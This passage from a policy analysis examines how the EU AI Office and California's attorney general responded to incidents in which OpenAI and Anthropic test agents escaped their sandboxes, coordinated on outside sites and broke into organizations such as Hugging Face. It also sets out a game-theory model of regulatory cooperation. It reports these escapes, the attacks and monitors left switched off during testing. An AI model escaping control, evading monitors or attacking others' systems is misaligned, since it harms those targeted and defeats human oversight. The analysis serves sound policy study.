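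Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that OpenAI did not report the German wiki incident either. This conflicts with a Reuters account, relayed by The Next Web, in which Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on September 7 that a report on the wiki had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it.

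The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports only that the Commission had received "an incident report from OpenAI". One of the news organizations may have misunderstood which incident Regnier meant. OpenAI may also have filed a report only after the researchers exposed the wiki, in which case Euractiv could have meant that OpenAI failed to report in time. A regulator can learn little about a company's candor from a report filed after the newspapers have the story.

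| Incident | When it happened | How the public learned of it | Report to the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May 2026 | Outside researchers | No formal report by mid-September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | During testing; disclosed by July 31 | Anthropic | Told the Commission before the public |

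On September 16, OpenAI published the disclosure framework it had promised when it confirmed the wiki incident. The framework was intended to speed up its reporting of misalignment, meaning cases in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI also revealed further cases of misalignment. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had looked for information about an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents and found none, so the new framework was a change, at least on paper.

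### From conversations to formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information", but he did not find them simple. The office also asked companies whose models may pose systemic risks about their duties under Article 55, which include reporting incidents.

The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after public release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

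Virkkunen did not name the developers that had received the safety questions. She said the Commission had not asked every provider, because it was already in very close dialogue with some of them. A company can thus avoid a formal request by talking openly to the office, which gives it a practical reason to cooperate. But the office may then rely more on informal answers from such companies, and mistakes in informal answers are harder to punish.

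In early September Regnier told the industry on the Commission's behalf that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. This was a warning against ritualism, since a company could easily file a form on time without explaining what it would change.

By October the Commission had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, the news agency dpa-AFX reported on October 9 in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. It is not entirely clear that this was a separate round of requests. In speeches on October 9 and 14, Virkkunen described the same topics as in August, and named neither company in the second speech.

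Her tone was firm but not hostile. She said that AI must remain under human control and that "we stand ready to take all necessary steps", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). She did not call the companies reckless or dishonest. The ACCC's chair had been much harsher about the transformer makers, though a court had already imposed penalties on them.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes the questions, based on a report in the newsletter Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

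The AI Office can send these requests to any provider of a general-purpose model, even one it does not suspect of anything, so none of them is a finding that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and may fine the company if it ignores that one too.

Bloomberg reported on December 4, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported no further step as of December 6.

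### Whether OpenAI had to report

It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the law by not formally reporting the RubyGems incident. The law is unclear about which incidents a company must report, and lawyers disagree about whether the reporting duty covers research at all.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists as a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Taking over an abandoned wiki does not obviously lead to any of these results. Nobody stole anything from it, and nobody has shown measurable harm. The Code's deadlines do not clearly apply either, because they cover cybersecurity breaches and the same kinds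 of serious harm.

The other dispute is about whether the Act applies to a model that a company is still testing. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, argues that there was no clear duty to report even the Hugging Face attack. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market, but the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. OpenAI has also said that it never released the model chiefly responsible.

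The European DIGITAL SME Alliance disagrees, because one of the other models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. If the law covers an incident only when a released model is involved, a similar attack carried out entirely by unreleased models might not be covered. That would be odd, since a developer's unreleased models are often its most capable.

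Bloomberg's sources also said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even if the research exemption covers the tests themselves. This would let the Commission ask whether the companies should have foreseen that their models might escape, without first deciding whether an escape is a "serious incident". The EU's courts might not accept this argument, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies that broadly.

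The incidents happened after the duty to report began to apply in August 2025, but before the AI Office could enforce it. Nobody has established that OpenAI violated the duty. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's choices that the company may interpret the duty fairly narrowly and report only the most serious cases. That interpretation may be wrong, but acting on it would differ from knowingly hiding something the law plainly required OpenAI to report.

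### The open letter and the companies' position

In November 2026 three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter asking the leaders of EU countries to fully enforce the rules. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the letter argues that the latest models have acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities and that AI systems attacked European computers in incidents where developers lost control of them.

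The signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with "the full escalation ladder", from model evaluations to removal from the market and fines. This demand is compatible with the enforcement pyramid because it need not mean using every sanction at once.

The letter's second demand, that the EU build the capacity to check companies' claims, may be more useful. Many of the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. Unless it can check these declarations, the AI Office can do little to raise the chance of detecting a false one.

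The letter also backs a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI and argues that enforcement would benefit European companies.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to Bloomberg about the possible investigations. OpenAI has been clearest in public about the wiki incident, which it treated as a case of misalignment. It said the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events. This is reasonable, because the Code contains no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behavior that causes no damage. But OpenAI could have told the AI Office anyway, and the lack of a deadline does not explain why its leaders stayed quiet for weeks after they knew.

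Well before these incidents, the software trade association BSA urged the Commission in *EU* (2025) to focus reporting on serious harms, such as those that materially affect people's health or safety. The EPA's experience gives this request for a narrow duty some force, because trivial reports could overwhelm a small office. But a harmless incident can still be a warning. The wiki showed that OpenAI's agents were coordinating on an outside website without permission. METR's investigation found that many agents coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face two months later.

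OpenAI may not have noticed the wiki activity in time to prevent that attack. If it did, a prompt report would have given officials and other developers a reason to ask how well test environments contained their agents. Without a report, other developers lacked a warning from another company's experience, much as TWA did before its 1974 crash.

### What cooperation revealed and what it missed

The Commission learned of the two most serious known cases, the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's three break-ins, through cooperation, before it had any power to punish the companies. Officials did not need to threaten fines, and OpenAI and Anthropic later supplied documents voluntarily. An adversarial regulator might have received the same notifications, but probably more slowly and with more lawyers involved.

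However, Hugging Face had already discovered and reported the attack, and the FBI had become involved. Under the disclosure model, OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent by then, because someone was likely to trace the attack to it. The wiki, by contrast, had been dormant, and apparently nobody there noticed what the agents were doing. OpenAI therefore had a better chance of keeping the incident quiet, and for a while it did. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI may have thought the wiki unimportant. But both cases fit what the model would predict of a company that discloses mainly when it expects to be found out.

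OpenAI offered early model access but was not open about everything else. A company can give generous access to a finished product and still say little about embarrassing events during development. A regulator that gives a company "increased trust" for signing a code or granting access should probably not extend that trust to the company's account of its own incidents.

Friendly supervision also cannot uncover what the company has missed. Two people searching the internet found the wiki activity, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught when it happened. At little cost, the office could pay researchers to look for traces of escaped agents or make it easy for website owners to report them.

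The evidence on safety spending is thinner. *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), another machine-written OECD summary, describes a two-week halt to work on OpenAI's most advanced models, added security, and stricter monitoring. The halt must have been expensive. The summary appeared on August 19, before the AI Office sent its first requests, so the requests did not cause these changes. The Office's approaching powers might have contributed, but so might bad publicity or the company's own alarm. OpenAI promised its reporting framework right after outsiders exposed the wiki, which suggests publicity was the main cause in that case.

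The Commission's formal powers have so far let it ask better questions but have not produced public results. It has not announced a finding against either company or fined one. It has also not published their replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies revealed anything new.

Even so, asking for the number of incidents is clever. A company can plausibly argue that the law did not require it to report an odd event on an old wiki. Omitting that event when the Commission formally asks for a count would be much harder to defend, because a misleading answer is itself punishable. The companies' lawyers could still dispute which events qualify as incidents, or argue that the research exemption limits what the AI Office may ask. But the request gives both companies a clear occasion to disclose anything they have kept quiet, and an omission after that would look much more like concealment.

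The AI Office's question about what the companies have changed is also useful, because their answers give the office a written list of safety measures. If another agent escapes, the office can check which measures the company carried out.

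## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, less than seven weeks after announcing a subpoena. The European Commission was still sending the company questions at the time. Bonta had settled a different matter with OpenAI by negotiation a year earlier, so he has now tried both enforcement styles on the same developer.

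### The 2025 agreement

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. To limit its legal risk, it needed Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, not to object.

Relations between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, were friendly. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta was "encouraged" by a talk with Sam Altman about a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, and that he thought OpenAI was working urgently on changes. A month later, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced that a year and a half of investigation and negotiation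 had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions. The most important requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can demand safeguards and halt a model's release. OpenAI also agreed to publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission and to meet the attorney general's staff regularly.

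Critics doubted the agreement from the start. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) pointed to unanswered questions about how the nonprofit would stay independent of the company, and OpenAI did not respond when the outlet asked for details.

The safety committee has used its power at least a little. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that nobody had pushed back. Delays are expensive for an AI developer, so this is some evidence that the committee can make OpenAI pay for safety. But the dates of the requests and the reasons for them are not public, and the requests may predate the agreement.

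In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed each of the 20 commitments. It rated five as kept and presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, mostly because it found no sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially broken, including the duty to put the mission first on safety issues. It found no public evidence that the safety committee, whose members work part-time, had any staff of its own. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told the committee about the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

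The coalition is not neutral, but the eight presumptions are a problem no matter who counts them. Bonta may know more from his private meetings with OpenAI, and the agreement lets him hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. He has not publicly said that he has hired any.

Bonta also had the most leverage before he signed. Once OpenAI had restructured, he could have punished a broken promise by trying to unwind the transaction, but companies rarely expect an official to use such a drastic power.

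### What Bonta alleges

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and announced it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026). His tone was still measured. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball quotes him as saying that frontier models can be legitimate tools for cyber defense, that developers who fail to prevent attacks should be "held legally accountable", and that his office would determine whether OpenAI was one of those developers.

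By November he had decided that it was. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on an internal culture that puts growth and speed before safety. He makes his factual claims "on information and belief", which means he thinks they are true but has yet to prove them.

One set of claims falls under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that it instead removed the safeguards it builds into its released models, tested the experimental models in an environment with known flaws, broke its internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped.

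The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. Bonta argues that governments, businesses and ordinary people should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. Three former makers of lead paint lost such a case and eventually settled for $305 million. But OpenAI can reply that its agents harmed particular organizations rather than the public. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing material.

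The defendants are OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that the 2025 agreement put in charge of safety. The complaint's title page cites older, more general statutes, not that agreement or California's AI safety law.

### What OpenAI could lose

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants it to return money it obtained improperly, surrender any profits from the violations, and pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

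The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 escapes were one violation by both defendants, the total would be trivial:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the judge instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians OpenAI had misled, the same formula would give $5 billion. The higher range is plausible. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

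The court orders probably matter more for safety than the money does. A judge could require specific monitoring or isolation of test systems and punish OpenAI for contempt if it failed to comply. Such an order would also give OpenAI a way to put the matter behind it, which Bonta's language does not. He titled his announcement *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). In his November 22 newsletter, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he again accused OpenAI of disregarding red flags. News organizations had reported no later court filing by early December.

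### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta says OpenAI then refused to provide details of all of them. He says it answered his subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

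If this is right, OpenAI disclosed the number under formal questioning but not the facts behind it. The number is still useful, because the European Commission asked OpenAI how many incidents there had been in the same month, and the two governments could compare the answers.

However, the gap between 80 and 27 may partly reflect different definitions, since one escape might affect several websites or none. OpenAI announced on September 30 that it had notified 100 outside organizations about misaligned activity by its models, so it was not hiding that the problem was widespread. Redactions are also common when a company answers a subpoena, and some of these records may describe security flaws that other organizations have not yet fixed. Six and a half weeks is not long for a dispute over documents. Still, OpenAI must have had some kind of list to count 80 incidents, and Bonta says it would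 not hand over the details.

OpenAI disputes that it has been stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company pointed to its detailed technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, the notices it had sent and its new disclosure framework. OpenAI said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and promised to keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

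The complaint that OpenAI was singled out is partly fair, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems. But more of OpenAI's agents did so, and with more sophistication, so an official who can bring only one case would reasonably start with OpenAI.

### When disclosures become evidence

OpenAI itself published much of the evidence that it should have seen the attack coming. Not For Private Gain uses the company's disclosures to reconstruct the weeks before the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on July 7. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

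The timeline strongly favors California. In the complaint, Bonta also cites later attacks that "OpenAI and third parties have identified" as proof that the danger continues.

Lawyers at other developers will have noticed that California's AI law did not require OpenAI to publish its technical report (as explained below), and that a vaguer report would have given Bonta less to use in his lawsuit. The next company with an escaped agent might therefore release two paragraphs instead of a timeline, or tell its engineers to discuss the causes by phone to avoid a written record. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed such failures, and that the others' silence did not mean they had none. If only the developers that disclose get sued, the others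 will conclude that they were right to stay silent.

But it would be strange to let a company escape liability by confessing. Bonta's deception claim is about what OpenAI promised before the attack. A developer that wins customers by advertising careful testing and then tests carelessly should not keep what it gained, however honest its later report. If publishing a report gave immunity, a developer could take the same risk repeatedly and avoid liability by reporting it each time.

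OpenAI also wasn't fully candid. It announced its role in the attack only after Hugging Face had gone public, and it was outside researchers who exposed the German wiki. Regulators don't owe a company much credit for disclosing facts that were about to come out anyway.

The law already partly addresses this problem. In California, a plaintiff generally can't use repairs a company made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault, because companies might otherwise put off the repairs. This rule would help OpenAI if Bonta tried to use the company's new safeguards as evidence of fault, but it doesn't cover a company's own account of what went wrong. Federal law is more protective in aviation, where it bars anyone suing for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence. This makes it easier for the board to get frank cooperation.

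A legislature could borrow from both approaches by forbidding the state to base a penalty solely on an incident report a company volunteered. Officials could still use the report to decide what to investigate and still sue over false promises or hidden incidents. The state and the company would then argue about whether the state would have found each document without the report, which could take a long time and be expensive.

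Under such a rule, Bonta would have a stronger case on the incidents OpenAI kept from the public than on the June and July timeline. This distinction seems right, because penalizing the 50 or so undisclosed incidents would encourage other developers to publish theirs, but developers would write shorter voluntary reports if they were penalized for the contents. Bonta's complaint does not clearly separate what OpenAI withheld from what it published, and it gives OpenAI no credit for what it did publish.

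Nobody knows yet whether the lawsuit has made developers less open. The best early evidence will be the next voluntary report of a serious incident from a developer.

### What California's AI law required

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are not public.

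According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. The reporting duty mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The attack was far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Another category in the law might have fitted better, which covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts evaluations designed to bring out that behavior, and KQED reads it as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. A lawyer for the state might answer that OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and had not asked them to evade OpenAI's own controls. No court has decided the point.

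Because of this gap, a developer did not have to tell California that its agents had attacked another company for two and a half days, but the state could sue the developer for endangering the public once the news came out. A clear duty to report would have been fairer to OpenAI and more useful to everyone else.

OpenAI now says it wants a broader law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that on August 21, 2026, the company asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents while a model is still being trained or evaluated. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could protect the public but also burden OpenAI's smaller rivals. OpenAI said its own stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to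 frontier research". It said this before Bonta announced his investigation, so his lawsuit cannot have caused that spending.

The penalties under SB 53 are modest for a company of OpenAI's size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or follow its framework, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company, roughly a quarter, is worth close to $200 billion.

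### Employees who talk to outsiders

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers among employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company and keep them updated on their reports.

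The list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. Duball relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three employees confirmed being OpenAI's contact with the evaluators METR and Redwood Research during their reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

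OpenAI may be right about that, since even an employee with good motives can share too much. But its engineers now have reason to be careful about what they tell METR, regardless of the company's agreements with evaluators. In its *Public policy agenda*, OpenAI supports whistleblower protections in state law. A legislature writing such protections could add approved evaluators to the list of people employees may safely tell.

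### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation that OpenAI had broken the law. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had just released and was treating as highly capable at cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released it without them. Breaking its framework would violate SB 53.

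OpenAI denied this and said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own over long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

The accusation has had no known result. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as something "some have claimed", and Bonta had not announced a penalty for it.

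What OpenAI did next may matter more than who was right. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has kept:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches a critical danger level | Stop further development | No such commitment |
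| Outside testing | Work with third parties | "May" seek their input |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI can now break the stronger promises with less legal risk, because the framework it wrote for SB 53 leaves them out. The timing does not prove that the February complaint caused the change, and OpenAI may have wanted a document that matched the two laws. But any company has a reason to promise less if the state can fine it for breaking its promises but cannot tell it what to promise. To prevent this, SB 53 would have to set minimum contents for a framework, such as coverage of models that a developer uses internally.

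New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, will set a stricter deadline, giving large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The faster deadline will help when the law plainly covers an incident, but it will also make early reports less complete. OpenAI, for example, needed more than a month to publish its technical account of the Hugging Face attack. New York officials should therefore expect corrections and not treat an honest mistake in the first report as a lie.

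### Why no regulator can promise leniency

Even if Bonta had offered to waive all penalties in return for a full account of the 80 incidents, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have hesitated, because several other authorities were also interested.

| Authority | Action | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Lawsuit, June 2026 | Alleged deception about ChatGPT's dangers, including to children |
| Alabama | Subpoena announced August 24, 2026 | Hugging Face attack |
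| 15 states, led by Iowa | Joint demand for information | Hugging Face attack |
| Federal Trade Commission | Inquiry into several developers | Risks to consumers |
| California | Subpoena in September, lawsuit in November 2026 | Loss of control of AI agents |
| European Commission | Information requests | Incidents and safety practices |

Some of these officials were hostile from the beginning. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" when he announced his subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued both OpenAI and Altman, and said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that they had ignored safety warnings. Most state attorneys general are elected, and they risk little by speaking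 harshly about a famous company.

The coalition of states took a milder step. It demanded transparency and accountability, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A Reuters story, relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险* (2026), lists Arkansas, Texas and Utah among the members. It also quotes a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, who called the agency's inquiry the first formal US enforcement action on runaway AI agents.

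If five authorities can each fine a developer 20 for the same incident and one waives its fine in return for a confession, the developer saves 20, but the confession may help the other four collect 80. In the disclosure model, those four fines become part of *L*, the cost of exposure that no single official can remove. Companies had a similar reason to distrust state immunity for environmental audits, because the federal EPA could still pursue them.

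One advantage of having several enforcers is that a developer cannot protect itself by winning over one office. Bonta's good relations with Altman in 2025 did not stop Florida from suing. A false answer is also riskier when several officials ask about the same events, because the developer has to give all of them the same story.

States can reduce the problem by acting together. California and Delaware coordinated their conditions for OpenAI's restructuring, and in 1998 the big tobacco companies settled with 46 states at once. In a joint agreement, participating states could promise a developer that they would all treat a reported incident the same way. The agreement would be much easier to write before the next incident than after several states had sued. But it would not bind private plaintiffs or the European Commission, and officials like Marshall and Uthmeier would have to give up some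 of their freedom to sue.

The federal government has taken a gentler approach. In the week of Bonta's subpoena, OpenAI and other developers accepted a nonbinding White House framework of internal oversight and independent audits. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Semafor that the companies still had to make the commitments more specific. If OpenAI publishes a specific promise under the framework and breaks it, a state could use that promise as evidence in a later lawsuit.

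## When to cooperate and when to escalate with an AI developer

Rob Bonta negotiated with OpenAI in 2025 and sued it in 2026, while the European Commission has so far kept asking questions. Both have to think beyond the current case, because how they treat a developer this year affects how openly it will deal with them next year. The political scientist John Scholz analyzed this problem as a repeated game in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984). He assumed that firms care only about their costs, so his argument for cooperation does not depend on shame or goodwill. Braithwaite reached similar advice from a contrary view of human motives.

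### Scholz's enforcement game

In each round the firm chooses whether to comply or evade, and the regulator chooses between flexible and strict enforcement. Scholz illustrated this with two California pollution cases. In one, a firm changed its production process with officials' unofficial consent, and cut emissions further and more cheaply than the legally required scrubber would have. In the other, a firm fought a similar rule for years and then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. Scholz put rough numbers on these two outcomes and made up the two in which one side exploits the other:

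| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

The regulator gets 25 more tons removed by being strict, and the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the other does. If they met only once, they would probably end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, even though both prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

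The regulator and the firm can do better if they deal with each other repeatedly. Scholz recommends that the regulator play tit for tat, a strategy that did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. The regulator starts out flexible, gets strict in the round after the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies.

This only works on a firm that cares enough about later rounds. Scholz measures how much it cares with *w*, the value today of a dollar the firm will receive in the next round. It combines financial discounting with the chance that there will be a next round. A company with a 20 percent cost of capital has a *w* of about 0.8 if a round lasts a year. In the pollution example, complying is in the firm's interest when *w* is above 0.5.

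### When cheating pays for a developer

Suppose an AI developer earns 3 in each round if it follows a safety rule, 5 in a round when it cheats undetected, and 1 in every round after the regulator catches it. To keep the algebra short, assume that the regulator reacts after one round and then punishes the developer forever. Complying is worth

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *w*)

and cheating is worth

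5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

Complying is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives

3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w* = 5 − 4*w*, so *w* ≥ 0.5

Now suppose that skipping the safety work could win a race against a rival, which raises the gain from cheating to 9:

3 ≥ 9(1 − *w*) + *w* = 9 − 8*w*, so *w* ≥ 0.75

If the regulator also needs two rounds to catch the developer, the developer collects 9 twice before the punishment starts:

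3 ≥ 9(1 − *w*²) + *w*² = 9 − 8*w*², so *w*² ≥ 0.75 and *w* ≥ 0.87 (approximately)

| Earnings while cheating | Rounds before punishment | Lowest *w* at which complying pays | Developer with *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | Complies |
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 | Complies |
| 9 | 2 | 0.87 | Cheats |

An ordinary company would therefore comply in the first two cases and cheat in the third. Scholz makes the same point by treating slow detection as a longer round. If a round lasts two years instead of one, *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.64.

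Developers may also doubt that the game will continue. If a developer sees a 10 percent chance each year that it will win the race outright, or that politicians will abolish the regulator, its *w* drops from 0.8 to 0.72, which is low enough for it to cheat in the second case too.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Scholz recommends forgiveness, which permanent punishment rules out. He points out that a firm on a permanent blacklist has no reason to start complying again. But quick forgiveness has a drawback when the gain from cheating is large.

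Suppose a developer that has cheated can regain its good standing by complying through one round of strict enforcement, in which it earns 0. If cheating gains it 5, it does at least as well by complying all along when 3 + 3*w* is at least 5, so *w* must be at least about 0.67. If cheating gains it 9, *w* would have to be at least 2, which is impossible. The developer would then do better to cheat, accept its punishment, regain its good standing and cheat again than to keep complying. Scholz excludes this case by assuming that taking turns exploiting each other yields less than steady cooperation, but that assumption may fail in an AI race.

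At a *w* of 0.8, the regulator would have to keep up the strict treatment for four rounds to cancel the gain from cheating. It could also take away the gain directly, as the EPA does when it makes a company pay back what it saved. Officials can still forgive a developer, but they should first make sure it has lost what it gained by cheating.

All these payoffs are invented, so the thresholds show only what makes cheating more attractive. Scholz left empirical testing to others, and the later survey of large Australian companies found little sign that officials played tit for tat.

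### Whether the game fits AI developers

Having only a few frontier developers mostly helps the regulator. Scholz worried about agencies that oversee so many different firms that one standard suits few of them. He also noted that agencies with a reputation for cooperation tended to have more contact with the firms they regulated. OSHA had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's milk and dairy division had one for every 63. An AI regulator could have many staff for each developer and get to know every company. However, a few large companies can also organize against a regulator more easily, for example by jointly offering to comply with a weaker standard. Officials can make this harder by dealing with each developer separately, so that a company gains by abandoning the joint position.

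The delay in months before a punishment matters more than the number of models released in the meantime, even though new models arrive quickly and an investigation may finish after the model in question is obsolete. In the two-round case, *w*² is the value today of a dollar on the day the punishment starts, so it depends on the length of the delay. The danger is that a developer gains much more in those months, or builds a lead that no later punishment can take away. Requiring developers to wait before using a new model to build the next one would give officials time to respond. METR's assessment at Anthropic took more than eleven weeks, so the wait would have to last months.

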